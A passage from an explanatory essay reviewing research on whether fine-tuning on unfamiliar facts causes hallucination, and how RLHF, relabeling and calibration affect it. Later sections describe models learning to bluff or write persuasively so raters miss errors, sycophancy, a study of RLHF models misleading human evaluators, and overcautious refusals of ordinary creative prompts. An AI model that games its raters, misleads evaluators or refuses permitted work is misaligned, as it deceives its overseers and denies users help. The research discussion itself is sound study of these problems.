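Gekhman and colleagues then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unfamiliar facts. The training and test sets had no subjects or objects in common, so a model couldn't pick up a test answer during training. Each run lasted 50 epochs (passes through the data), by which point the model had memorized all of it.

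### What unfamiliar facts did to accuracy

The more unfamiliar facts a training set contained, the worse the model did on the test questions, however long it trained. A linear regression summarizes the pattern:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · K − 8.3 · U

K is the number of known facts the model has learned to reproduce so far, divided by the size of the training set, and U is the same fraction for unfamiliar facts. Learning a training set of only known facts would raise accuracy from 36.9% to 44.2%, and learning one of only unfamiliar facts would lower it from 36.9% to 28.6%. The line fits well (R² = 0.86), though many of the data points come from successive epochs of the same run, so they aren't independent.

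The effect was largest when the training set contained only unfamiliar facts. Accuracy fell from 37.5% at the best stopping point to 25.8% after all 50 epochs. On highly known facts, which the pretrained model had answered correctly under every prompt, accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. Long training alone didn't cause this drop, because a model trained equally long on highly known facts still answered 98.4% of such questions correctly.

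The damage also spread to other kinds of question. On questions about seven relations that Gekhman and colleagues had kept out of training, the same regression gave +3.2 for known facts and −3.0 for unfamiliar ones, with an R² of 0.95. Accuracy fell by up to 6 points, compared with up to 14 on the relations in the training set. So training a model to say where unfamiliar places are makes it somewhat worse at saying who founded a company, which is the kind of generalization the argument predicted.

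### How much the result can bear

Models learn unfamiliar facts later than familiar ones. Accuracy on new questions peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when the model had learned most of the familiar facts in its training set but few of the unfamiliar ones. Gekhman and colleagues found almost no difference between models stopped at that point and models trained without the unfamiliar facts. Stopping there avoids most of the harm, though they warn that this is harder when fine-tuning covers many tasks with different best stopping points.

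The measure was also accuracy, which is only a proxy for hallucination. Gekhman and colleagues defend it by pointing out that the test questions on unfamiliar facts stay unanswerable whatever the training, so a gap between two models must come from facts that the pretrained model had. That is sound, but it means that the experiment doesn't measure what concerned Schulman, which was that a model would invent a title for a film it had never heard of. Every training target here was an answer, even in the sets with only known facts, so no model was trained to abstain and none could become more likely to guess when it didn't know. Instead, the models trained on unfamiliar facts got worse at questions they used to answer correctly. They may have lost those facts, or they may still have them but give different answers, and the experiment counts both as hallucination.

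Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model, on answers of a few words. They didn't test RL, so their results bear only on the claim that imitation does harm, and we can't tell from them whether RL on the same questions would have done better.

### Lost facts or a bad habit

*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, November 2025) looks for the mechanism. The researchers invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a field of study. They further pretrained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on short biographies of about 2,000 of these people, then fine-tuned it on questions and answers. Because the people were fictional, the researchers knew exactly which facts the model had seen.

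In each test, the researchers replaced the training examples for one attribute with examples about the 1,000 people the model had never read about. Replacing the birth year examples reduced accuracy on the birth years of people the model did know from 54.9% to 25.2%. Replacing the examples for other attributes had similar effects. Accuracy on attributes that kept familiar training examples fell by about three points at most, and accuracy on real-world questions fell from 19.9% to between 14.3% and 17.9%. Accuracy on the affected attribute fell by about half within one epoch, so early stopping may protect less than Gekhman's results suggest.

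Some of this drop may come from a lack of practice at retrieving birth years, not from damage done by the unfamiliar examples. The comparison model was trained on birth years it could retrieve from its biographies, while the other was trained only on birth years it couldn't retrieve. A lack of practice would also explain why Dang and colleagues found that even a few unfamiliar examples did great harm when the training set contained no familiar ones of that type. Training a model with no birth-year questions would separate the two explanations.

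Dang and colleagues also measured the network's attention to the person's name as it began its answer. Attention is how a transformer uses earlier tokens to compute the next one. As the share of unfamiliar facts grew, both accuracy and attention to the name fell. When the researchers added a penalty for changing the output of the attention layers, accuracy fell much less on the affected attribute and on real-world questions. The change in attention is therefore a likely cause of the drop in accuracy.

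The attention result fits Schulman's account well. A network that can't recall the birth years in its training data can still learn to answer with a year, without using the person's name. It then answers the same way for people whose birth years it has stored.

Another of their experiments suggests that the model keeps the facts it seems to forget. They trained a model on unfamiliar facts and finished with a small batch of familiar ones. When the batch made up 20% of the data, accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on familiar facts. A model trained on the same data in shuffled order did worse. The batch even improved accuracy on an attribute it had no examples of. Since a model can't relearn lost birth years from questions about universities, much of the damage must have been to its ability to retrieve facts it still had.

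Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026). They first replicated the 2024 result on three open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. In the smallest model, accuracy on highly known facts outside the training set peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned unfamiliar facts. Accuracy stayed stable when they left the unfamiliar facts out.

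Kaplan and colleagues then tested Schulman's explanation against interference, in which new facts disturb the stored facts that most resemble them. They taught the model the countries of invented places. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee." Both sets were equally unfamiliar, and the model learned both completely. If the harm came from a habit of answering without knowledge, as Schulman proposed, they reasoned that both sets should do about the same damage. With 10,000 new facts, accuracy on real places fell by 10.3 points after training on names and by 2.1 after training on codes. With a million facts, it fell by 39 points after training on names and by no more than 4 after training on codes. Names with one or two pieces replaced by code caused drops between those for full names and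 full codes.

Their explanation treats the network as a memory that pairs a vector k for each subject with a vector u for each answer. One training step on a new subject j with answer a changes the score of any answer y for an old subject h by

η · ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ · ⟨k_j, k_h⟩

Here η is the learning rate, ū is the average answer vector under the model's current predictions, and the angle brackets measure how much two vectors point the same way. The last factor is the overlap between the two subjects. Training the network to answer that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of "Greece" for Milan, because the network represents the two names similarly. After enough training steps, "Greece" scores higher than "Italy" for Milan. A code overlaps less with Milan than a name like Bergadena does, so training on the code raises the score of "Greece" for Milan by less.

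This is strong evidence about why models lose facts, but weaker evidence against Schulman's argument. Kaplan and colleagues count an answer as a hallucination only if the model got the question right before fine-tuning, so they didn't measure whether fine-tuning makes the model invent more answers about unfamiliar places. A habit of making up answers may also spread more readily to similar questions, so a model could learn to make up countries for codes and still recall the right countries for real cities. Kaplan and colleagues allow that interference may block access to a fact without erasing it, which would fit what Dang and colleagues saw.

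### A test in which the model could decline

The experiment closest to Schulman's claim uses ordinary instruction data and lets the model refuse. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) took answers that volunteers had written for an open chatbot project and split them into single claims. They tested whether the pretrained Qwen 3 4B could recall each claim by asking five differently worded questions, twice each. They then made three training sets in which the model could recall all, half or none of the factual claims. All three had the same prompts and the same 302 refusals. After fine-tuning, they asked each model for biographies of 500 people and checked the claims against Wikipedia.

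| Known claims in training answers | Refusals (of 500) | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

All three models were trained on the same number of refusals, but one later refused 214 times and another 4 times. A likely reason is that the training refusals were for questions the model didn't know the answer to. The model can therefore learn to refuse when a question is unfamiliar, provided the training answers contain only familiar claims. If many of those claims are unfamiliar too, the model can't use unfamiliarity to tell when to refuse, and it learns to answer anyway. This closely matches Schulman's prediction.

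However, the effect isn't proportional. Raising the share of known claims from none to half changed little, whereas Gekhman's regression would predict a steady improvement. The answers also differed in length, averaging 12.6 claims in the version with no known claims and 16.5 in the version with only known ones. The experiment covered one small model and one dataset, and the fact-checking was automatic.

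### Does full fine-tuning fill the gap?

Gekhman and colleagues updated all of a network's weights in fine-tuning, and the network learned the facts it had been missing. However, its accuracy on other questions was lowest once it had learned them all. Readers of Goldberg's note had objected that a network simply learns the missing fact, as in pretraining, if developers update all its weights, but this result supports them only on the questions in the training set.

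Kaplan and colleagues updated only part of the network. When they trained only the attention layers of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it learned 1% of the unfamiliar facts and still got 93% of the held-out known facts right. When they trained only the feed-forward layers, which store much of a network's factual knowledge, it learned 94% of the unfamiliar facts, but its accuracy on the known ones dropped to 78%. In the larger models, they had to restrict training further, to a single component of the attention layers. They also found that LoRA, which needs less computation because it trains only small added matrices, preserved known facts little better than full fine-tuning.

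These results also fit poorly with Schulman's account. On his account, a network that can't store the answer should learn to guess, so training that leaves the stored facts unchanged should give the worst results. Instead, it gave close to the best results for facts the model already knew. Kaplan and colleagues didn't test whether such a model bluffs more about unfamiliar facts, so that question remains open.

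The comparison with pretraining doesn't support the objection either. Dang and colleagues repeated their experiment with the questions and answers as continued pretraining text. In a short run the harm was mild, with accuracy on birth years at 56.0% instead of 65.5%. With ten times as much data, accuracy was 13.0% instead of 81.7%. They concluded that the number of weight updates matters more than what the training stage is called. However, their texts were question-and-answer pairs about a few attributes, whereas ordinary pretraining mixes new facts with vast amounts of familiar material.

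Fine-tuning can teach a model new facts with much less damage to what it already knows. Kaplan and colleagues trained a model on known facts for one epoch and saved a copy. They then continued training with unfamiliar facts added, while penalizing the model for moving its token probabilities away from the copy's. Accuracy on known facts fell by 2 points instead of about 15, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as it did without the penalty. RLHF uses a similar KL penalty, so if RL preserves knowledge better than SFT does, that may be partly due to the penalty rather than the reward.

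### Copying a stronger model

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) examined models trained on a stronger model's answers. Schulman had expected such models to hallucinate more. According to the summary in *Gradual Learning* (Li, Fu et al., 2024), the models learned the style of the answers more than the facts, which can lead them to state falsehoods confidently.

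This fits the prediction but doesn't establish the cause. A model that imitates a confident style without the knowledge behind it will sound more reliable than it is, even if it makes no more errors than before. Gekhman and colleagues list Gudibande's paper among those that state the conjecture about unfamiliar facts, not those that tested it. *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (2026) notes that neither Gudibande's paper nor Schulman's talk quantified hallucination.

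Kaplan and colleagues measured how much Alpaca, the recipe Schulman had criticized, harmed what a model knew. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5-1.5B on 15,000 Alpaca examples, and its accuracy on a held-out set of facts fell slightly, from 82.0% to 79.5%. With the penalty for drifting from a saved copy of the model, accuracy instead rose to 85.2%, and the model followed instructions at least as well.

There is also some evidence that fine-tuning on text from a better-informed model can make a model less factual. Gekhman and colleagues cite a result from Lin and colleagues, who found that a model became less factual when fine-tuned on text from a version that could look things up than on text from its own pretrained version. But a model's own answers aren't always better targets, since they contain its mistakes. When Becker and colleagues used the pretrained model's answers as targets, 34.0% of the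 claims in the fine-tuned model's biographies were supported, compared with 36.0% when they used the volunteers' answers.

### Teaching "I don't know" by imitation

The most serious challenge to the case for RL is a supervised method that changes the target answers. Gekhman and colleagues took the training set that was half known and half unfamiliar, and replaced every unfamiliar answer with "I don't know." The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions, and its accuracy on those it answered rose from 43.0% to 61.8%. The results as shares of all test questions are as follows.

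| Training targets | Stopping point | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original answers | early | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| "I don't know" for unfamiliar facts | early | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| original answers | after 50 epochs | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know" for unfamiliar facts | after 50 epochs | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

At the early stopping point, relabeling reduced wrong answers by about 35 percentage points and correct answers by about 7. If a correct answer gains one point and a wrong answer loses one, the score rises from −14 to +14 per 100 questions. Relabeling also prevented the decline from long training, keeping accuracy on answered questions at 61.8%. The method works on the same feature of fine-tuning that Schulman blamed: Kang and colleagues found that models respond to unfamiliar questions with the kind of response paired with unfamiliar examples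 in their training data.

Gekhman and colleagues relabeled a fact only if all 170 sampled answers were wrong, so the model was still trained to answer questions that it got right only once in a hundred tries. A stricter rule, which trained the model to answer only questions it got right more often, should remove some of the remaining errors.

In *Alignment for Honesty*, Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) made the threshold for answering adjustable. They sampled ten of the model's answers to each of 8,000 trivia questions and computed the fraction that were correct. If the fraction was at least τ, they trained the model to give one of its own correct answers, and otherwise to admit ignorance. A model that learned this rule perfectly would answer whenever its chance of being right was at least τ. This is also the best policy under the grading rule from Kalai and colleagues when its threshold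 t equals τ. Relabeling can therefore aim at the same behavior as RL with a ternary reward, which ranks abstentions between correct and wrong answers.

One variation used every sampled answer as a training example but replaced the wrong ones with "I don't know". A question the model gets right nine times out of ten then contributes nine correct answers and one "I don't know". Another variation added a statement such as "I'm about 90% confident" to the answers.

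Yang and colleagues scored the model on prudence and over-conservativeness. Prudence is the share of questions the model declines, among those it didn't answer correctly before training and now either declines or gets wrong. Over-conservativeness is the share of questions it answered correctly before training that it now declines. They report a marked gain in honesty, which is the average of prudence and one minus over-conservativeness, and found that asking for honesty in the prompt was not enough. However, they started from Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had already trained on human preferences, so this isn't a clean test of SFT alone.

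In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) kept the correct answer in every target and added "I am sure" if the model had got the question right before training or "I am unsure" if it hadn't. They scored models by average precision, which is high when a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, their method raised a 13-billion-parameter model's score from 51.9 to 68.9 in subjects it had trained on and from 67.4 to 77.4 in new ones. Smaller models gained less, and ordinary fine-tuning sometimes scored higher. On a set of factual questions from new domains, for example, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 78.1 with ordinary fine-tuning and 74.6 with R-Tuning.

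The main dispute about these methods is whether the skill of refusing carries over to new kinds of question. Zhang and colleagues call refusal a meta-skill because training on several tasks together also helped on a dataset the model hadn't seen. *Rejection Improves Reliability* (2024), which proposes an RL method instead, reports that SFT for honesty often generalized poorly in its experiments.

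The tradeoff is worse in long answers. Becker and colleagues removed from the volunteers' answers every claim that their model couldn't recall, and replaced an answer with a refusal when too little was left. The resulting model refused 252 of 500 biography requests, compared with 4 after ordinary SFT. The share of claims with support rose from 36.0% to 56.2%. That works out to about 78% fewer unsupported claims, but also 49% fewer supported ones. The model also became too cautious elsewhere, refusing 30 of 541 prompts in a test of instruction-following. Most of the refused prompts asked for creative writing, where there was little to get wrong.

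According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta applied a version of this idea to its Llama 3 models by keeping the instruction-tuning examples in line with what the models had learned in pretraining. This shows that Meta found the diagnosis persuasive, but one can't tell from the released models how much this step contributed to reducing hallucination.

### Does relabeling refute the argument?

In Gekhman's test, relabeling only the targets that Schulman blamed removed most of the wrong answers. This supports Schulman's diagnosis but counts against Goldberg's conclusion that developers must use RL, at least in the usual sense of the term.

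However, the labels for relabeling have to come from checking whether the model's own attempts were right, which is the same information that a ternary reward uses. Under Goldberg's broad definition of RL, relabeling even counts as a single round of RL. The experiments therefore support using feedback on the model's own answers over a fixed set of human ones, but they don't show whether the RL algorithm adds anything.

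The check may not need an answer key. In one version of R-Tuning, Zhang and colleagues asked the model each question ten times and measured how much its answers varied, using the entropy −Σ p ln p, where p is the frequency of each distinct answer. Ten identical answers give 0, and an even split between two gives 0.69. They marked the more variable half of the questions as unsure, which generally worked better than comparing one answer with the key. But a model that repeats the same mistake ten times will count as sure.

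One practical advantage of RL is that it tests the model throughout training, whereas relabeling tests it only once, before fine-tuning changes what it can recall. Li and colleagues fine-tuned two models on "maybe known" facts only, then sorted all the facts again. In Qwen2-7B, 31% of the weakly known facts had moved up at least one category, while 9% of the highly known ones had dropped to weakly known or unknown. In Llama 3 8B, the figures were 43% and 1%. Some of these changes are chance variation between tests, but many labels would be out of date by the end of training. A developer can relabel and train again, and after enough rounds the procedure becomes hard to distinguish from RL.

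None of these supervised experiments also trained the same starting model with RL on the same questions. Becker and colleagues came closest, using OLMo 3 7B, whose developers published checkpoints from each stage of training. The final checkpoint had gone through SFT, preference training and RL on verifiable tasks. Becker and colleagues fine-tuned the same pretrained model on their rewritten answers alone. In descriptions of 500 varied people, places and things, 82.7% of their model's claims had support, compared with 78.5% for the final checkpoint. In biographies, 47.3% of their model's claims had support, compared with 51.8% for the final checkpoint, which refused almost twice as often. The two models had also learned from different instruction data, so neither result isolates the effect of RL.

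## Evidence from training on human preferences

Schulman and Goldberg were arguing for RLHF, the method behind ChatGPT, so the natural test is to compare a model trained on human preferences with one trained only on demonstrations. OpenAI had published such a comparison in early 2022, with Schulman as a co-author. The model trained only on demonstrations did better on the measure OpenAI called hallucination.

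### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, started from GPT-3, OpenAI's pretrained model of the time, in sizes of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. They hired about 40 contractors, selected partly by a screening test. The contractors wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts for the supervised training set. To train the reward model, they ranked four to nine model answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Most prompts came from OpenAI's customers.

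Ouyang and colleagues trained the supervised models for 16 epochs. Loss on held-out demonstrations rose after the first epoch, but they continued because further training produced answers that the reward model scored higher and the labelers preferred. By Schulman's account, this should have been harmful, because the models trained 16 times on answers from people with knowledge GPT-3 lacked.

In the RL stage, the model answered customers' prompts and the reward model scored each answer. A KL penalty with a weight of 0.02 kept the model close to its starting point. OpenAI trained one version with only this procedure. For the version it named InstructGPT, it also continued next-token training on pretraining text, because RL alone had made the model worse at several standard benchmarks.

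Two choices made it harder for this reward to detect falsehoods. The reward model had 6 billion parameters even when the model it scored had 175 billion, because larger reward models were unstable in training. The smaller model has probably stored fewer facts than the one it scores, so it will miss many invented claims. The labelers also put helpfulness first when they ranked answers for training. OpenAI asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation.

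### Which model made up less

In the best-known result, labelers found that InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3, on closed-domain tasks such as summarizing, where the answer should contain only what is in the supplied text. But this GPT-3 had no fine-tuning, so the difference includes any effect of the supervised training InstructGPT received before RL.

A reader of Goldberg's note pointed this out in 2023, citing a chart in the InstructGPT paper that also includes the supervised model. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the announcement of the models, originally came with a table of the values. OpenAI gave these rates, with all model sizes combined:

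| Model | Answers with made-up information |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 41.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 7.8% |
| InstructGPT | 17.2% |

InstructGPT's rate is lower here than the paper's 21%, but either figure is more than twice the rate of the supervised model.

Another reader replied that combining the sizes was misleading, and that an appendix shows the supervised model ahead only at 175 billion parameters, and only by a small margin. The combined rates make the second claim hard to believe. If each size contributed a third of the ratings, InstructGPT could end up 9.4 points behind overall only if it also trailed at a smaller size or trailed by at least 28 points at the largest.

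The objection is therefore right about the numbers, but they don't test Schulman's diagnosis, which applies only to closed-book questions. On a closed-domain task, the labeler and the model work from the same text, so there are no examples like "Solo" to teach the model to make things up. The 7.8% rate is consistent with Goldberg's expectation that supervised training would do well on such tasks.

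The numbers are stronger evidence against RLHF as a remedy for hallucination. Closed-domain tasks are the easiest for human raters to check, because the source text is in front of them. If RLHF can't reduce fabrication more than supervised training does on these tasks, there is little reason to expect it to do so on obscure facts that raters would have to look up.

There are other possible explanations for the gap. Ouyang and colleagues started RL from a different model than the supervised one in the comparison. That starting model had trained on the demonstrations for only 2 epochs, with some pretraining text mixed in, so the difference between 7.8% and 17.2% doesn't measure the effect of RL alone. Length may also matter, because a shorter summary has fewer places for an invented detail. In a separate toxicity test, Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the supervised model was writing very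 short or degenerate responses.

The labelers nevertheless preferred InstructGPT to the largest supervised model in about 73% of comparisons. They may not have been favoring fabrication, because summarizing, extracting information and answering questions about a supplied text made up only about 9% of the prompts. A model could do worse on all of those and still be preferred overall. But a developer who tracked only the preference score would have seen steady improvement.

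### Questions about popular misconceptions

Ouyang and colleagues also ran TruthfulQA, a closed-book test of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, such as the belief that coughing can stop a heart attack. Each answer gets one mark for truth and another for being informative, so "I have no comment" counts as true but uninformative. They tried a plain prompt containing six sample questions with answers, and a cautious version that also told the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it was completely certain.

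The results for the largest models are below, with automatic graders doing the marking. "RL only" is the version without pretraining text.

| Model | Prompt | False | True and informative | True but uninformative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | plain | 71.6% | 25.1% | 3.3% |
| Supervised | plain | 48.5% | 27.1% | 24.4% |
| RL only | plain | 24.5% | 75.2% | 0.3% |
| InstructGPT | plain | 28.8% | 68.9% | 2.3% |
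| GPT-3 | cautious | 56.2% | 24.2% | 19.6% |
| Supervised | cautious | 14.8% | 20.6% | 64.6% |
| RL only | cautious | 5.6% | 58.8% | 35.6% |
| InstructGPT | cautious | 39.0% | 31.5% | 29.5% |

With the plain prompt, both RL models gave far fewer false answers than the supervised model and more than twice as many useful true ones. This is the best evidence for RLHF in the paper. Extra caution can't explain the improvement, because the RL models almost never gave an uninformative answer.

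The gain depended on the model's version and size. At 1.3 billion parameters, InstructGPT gave true and useful answers to 28.5% of the questions with the plain prompt, compared with 26.7% for the supervised model and 52.4% for the RL-only model.

The cautious prompt comes closer to testing whether a model can tell when to abstain. It reduced the supervised model's false answers by 69% and its useful true answers by 24%. For the RL-only model, the reductions were 77% and 22%. Both models withheld false answers much more readily than true ones, and RL made little difference to how well they chose. InstructGPT, by contrast, lost more than half of its useful true answers and gave more false ones than before. With the cautious instruction but without the sample questions, its false answers fell to 18.5%, so how it declined depended heavily on the prompt.

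TruthfulQA is also an odd test of Schulman's claim, because it tests for popular misconceptions. A model that repeats one has usually been trained on many texts about the subject, and labelers may well recognize the falsehood. Schulman's argument about imitation concerns facts the model never learned, such as the title of an obscure film, and labelers are most likely to miss errors of that kind. So RLHF could make models much more truthful about whether coughing can stop a heart attack without making them any more likely to say when they don't know a film.

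Later work by OpenAI suggests that the content of the comparisons matters. For GPT-4, OpenAI added pairs of responses to the reward model's training data. One response in each pair contained hallucinations, and GPT-4 judged the other to be free of them. OpenAI reported accuracy of around 60% on TruthfulQA after its work on hallucination, compared with 30% for an earlier version. These results don't isolate the effect of RL, but the added pairs give the reward model examples of the error it is supposed to penalize.

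Without such measures, RLHF may not help. Lin, Gao and colleagues found that conventional SFT followed by RL doesn't make models more accurate and often leads them to state more falsehoods. They identified causes in both stages, and for SFT they blamed training on unfamiliar knowledge. That supports Schulman's diagnosis, but they evidently didn't find that ordinary RL fixed the problem.

### What happens to a model's confidence

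Schulman had expected RL to make use of a pretrained model's good calibration, but post-training damages that calibration, at least as measured by the model's word probabilities. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) cites Kadavath and colleagues (2022) and OpenAI's GPT-4 report as showing that RLHF can "collapse" a model's probabilities onto a few answers. The GPT-4 report is the usual reference for comparing calibration before and after post-training, and *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites it as evidence that RLHF hurts calibration even where accuracy improves.

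Newer open models show the same pattern. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared the base and post-trained versions of six Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They measured expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy across ten bands of confidence. The error ranged from 4 to 10 percentage points for the base models and from 11 to 42 points for the post-trained models in the chat format that users see, although every model was more accurate after post-training.

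Most of the increase in error came from the training itself. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues prompted the post-trained models without the chat format, as if they were base models, the average error was still 13 points higher than before post-training. The chat format added less than 3 points more.

Multiple-choice exams always offer the correct answer, so they can't show what a model does when it has no information about the answer. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 22,267 short factual questions, many of them about obscure subjects, and recorded the average probability that each model assigned to the words of its answer. The table, computed from the paper's counts, shows how often answers with an average of at least 95% were right.

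| Model | Base: answers at 95% or more | Base: share right | Post-trained: answers at 95% or more | Post-trained: share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 2,475 | 96% | 5,499 | 75% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,935 | 97% | 6,908 | 74% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1,444 | 97% | 5,592 | 89% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 1,746 | 97% | 5,326 | 89% |
| Qwen3-14B | 2,831 | 96% | 8,788 | 77% |

When a base model gave an answer at least 95% probability, the answer was right about 96% or 97% of the time, much as Schulman would have predicted. The post-trained models were that confident two to four times as often, and between a tenth and a quarter of those answers were wrong. Huang and colleagues emphasize the number of confident errors, which grew by a factor of 10 to 35.

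Those multiples are less certain than the general pattern. The base models saw sample questions and answers in the prompt, while the post-trained ones used the chat format. This difference may also partly explain why overall accuracy fell by 8 to 11 points after post-training. When Huang and colleagues gave both kinds of model the same bare prompt, the post-trained versions still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors. The counts also vary between experiments. Post-trained Qwen3-8B made 1,768 confident errors in the main comparison but 924 in the test of prompt formats.

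Imitation and preference training both seem to push a model toward a single answer. In a series of Llama checkpoints, Huang and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the imitation step, narrowed the range of answers the model considered, and that preference training then widened the lead of whichever answer was most likely. The preference training used direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model.

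The formula behind DPO helps to explain this. Its loss on each pair is

−ln( 1 / (1 + e^(−d)) )

where d measures how far training has raised the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. At d = 4 the loss is about 0.018, and at d = 8 it is about 0.0003. It never reaches zero, so more training on the same pair always pushes the two answers further apart. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the model has any basis for the preferred answer. Huang and colleagues added a limit on d that varies with the model's uncertainty. In long training runs on Mistral-7B, this reduced confident errors by up to 35% compared with ordinary DPO.

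Poor calibration of this kind makes a model's errors harder to catch from outside. It doesn't prove that the model bluffs more, because even a reward that makes a model abstain at exactly the right times can push its word probabilities toward 0 or 1. A common way to catch errors is to ask the model the same question several times and treat disagreement among the answers as a warning. Huang and colleagues scored a version of this method by how well it separated right answers from wrong ones, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect separation. It scored 0.78 on base models and 0.51 on post-trained ones. In 68% of the confident errors, the post-trained model repeated the same false answer when asked again. Some of the drop in score may come from sampling, since answers drawn from very concentrated probabilities rarely disagree, whether right or wrong.

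Instead of using word probabilities, a developer could ask the model how sure it is. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report that Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that post-trained models' stated confidence was better calibrated than their probabilities. That would support the case for RLHF, because users see what the model writes, not its probabilities.

The newer results are less encouraging. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed each model the four options of a question one at a time and asked for the percentage chance that each was correct. The average calibration error was 39 points for the base models and 61 for the post-trained ones in the chat format. The post-trained models' error was close to the 65 points a model would get by giving every option a 90% chance, since only one option in four is correct.

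They also found that a model gives higher confidence ratings to an answer that appears as its own. Moving the same answer from the user's part of the conversation to the assistant's raised the stated percentage by 18 points on average. When the models chose from verbal ratings between "very low" and "very high," the increase was equivalent to 27 points. The evidence for the answer was identical in both positions, so it can't explain the extra confidence. Presenting the model's answer as if the user had written it made the ratings more accurate without any retraining.

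Rewording a question can also change a model's answer, as OpenAI had noticed with ChatGPT. *Mapping from Meaning* compared Llama 2 with its RLHF-trained chat version and found that the chat version's answers varied more when a question was reworded.

### How raters can reward a bluff

RL is supposed to reduce hallucination because wrong answers score badly. But if a human rater misses an error, the model gets the score for a correct answer, which changes which policy scores highest.

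Suppose a rater gives +2 for a correct answer, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for "I don't know." If the rater catches every error, then under the threshold rule the model should answer when its chance of being right is above 60%.

Now let d be the share of wrong answers that the rater catches. A wrong answer then earns −3 with probability d and +2 otherwise, which averages 2 − 5d. If the model has a chance p of being right, its average reward for answering is

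2p + (1 − p)(2 − 5d) = 2 − 5d(1 − p)

This is above zero when p > 1 − 0.4/d.

| Share of errors caught | Answering pays when the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|
| 100% | 60% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 40% | 0% |

A rater who catches half of the errors therefore trains the model to answer whenever it has more than a 20% chance of being right, even though the scoring rule looks strict. If the rater catches 40% of errors, any answer with some chance of being right earns more on average than "I don't know." If the rater catches fewer than 40%, even an answer that is certain to be wrong earns a positive reward on average.

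The share of errors that raters catch also depends on how the model writes. Suppose a model is right 30% of the time and its rater catches half of its errors, giving an average reward of 0.25. If the model learns to write so persuasively that the rater catches only 30% of its errors, the reward rises to 0.95. To get the same reward by being right more often, it would have to raise its accuracy from 30% to 58%. For a model that doesn't know the facts, changing its style may be much easier than becoming more accurate.

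RLHF adds a further problem, because raters usually compare answers instead of scoring them. If raters choose an invented answer over "I don't know" 51% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the invention a reward advantage of 0.04. With InstructGPT's penalty weight of 0.02, training to the optimum would multiply the model's odds of inventing an answer over abstaining by e², or about 7. If raters choose the invention 60% of the time, the factor is several hundred million. Real training stops well short of this optimum, but the calculation shows how a slight preference among raters can make a model much more likely to invent answers.

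Training on human preferences can also make a model too cautious. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that InstructGPT hedged too much because they had told their labelers to reward "epistemic humility." When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that there were too many unpredictable factors to say.

Humble wording doesn't guarantee a truthful answer. Ouyang and colleagues asked InstructGPT why it is important to eat socks after meditating. The output included caveats that there was no clear answer and no hard scientific evidence, but it still cited invented experts who believe that eating a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. Ouyang and colleagues attributed the mistake to a shortage of training prompts with false premises, which more varied data could address.

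More recent evidence suggests that the scoring often favors confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Leng and colleagues, who found that the reward models used in RLHF tend to prefer confident responses whether or not they are correct, and that this makes the trained model overconfident. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* also cites research linking RLHF to sycophancy, in which a model adjusts its confidence to agree with the user. Leng's result doesn't directly measure human preferences, because reward models can acquire biases that the human raters didn't have. This distinction matters little for the trained model, since it learns from the reward model.

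### Do models learn to mislead their judges?

If models can earn reward more easily through style than through accuracy, RLHF could make them more convincing without making them more correct. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) reported this result on two tasks. In one, the model read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it and wrote an argument for its choice. In the other, it wrote computer programs. After RLHF, the models were better at convincing human evaluators but no better at the tasks. The paper presented this as an unintended effect of ordinary RLHF.

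Other researchers who wanted to build on the work then found serious problems in its code. The code cut each story to 482 tokens before showing it to the model, which left the great majority of the questions unanswerable. The reward model didn't see the story at all during RL. The trained models gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The supervised model that RL started from already chose B 88.5% of the time. In the programming task, about 30% of the problem descriptions exceeded the length limit and lost their endings.

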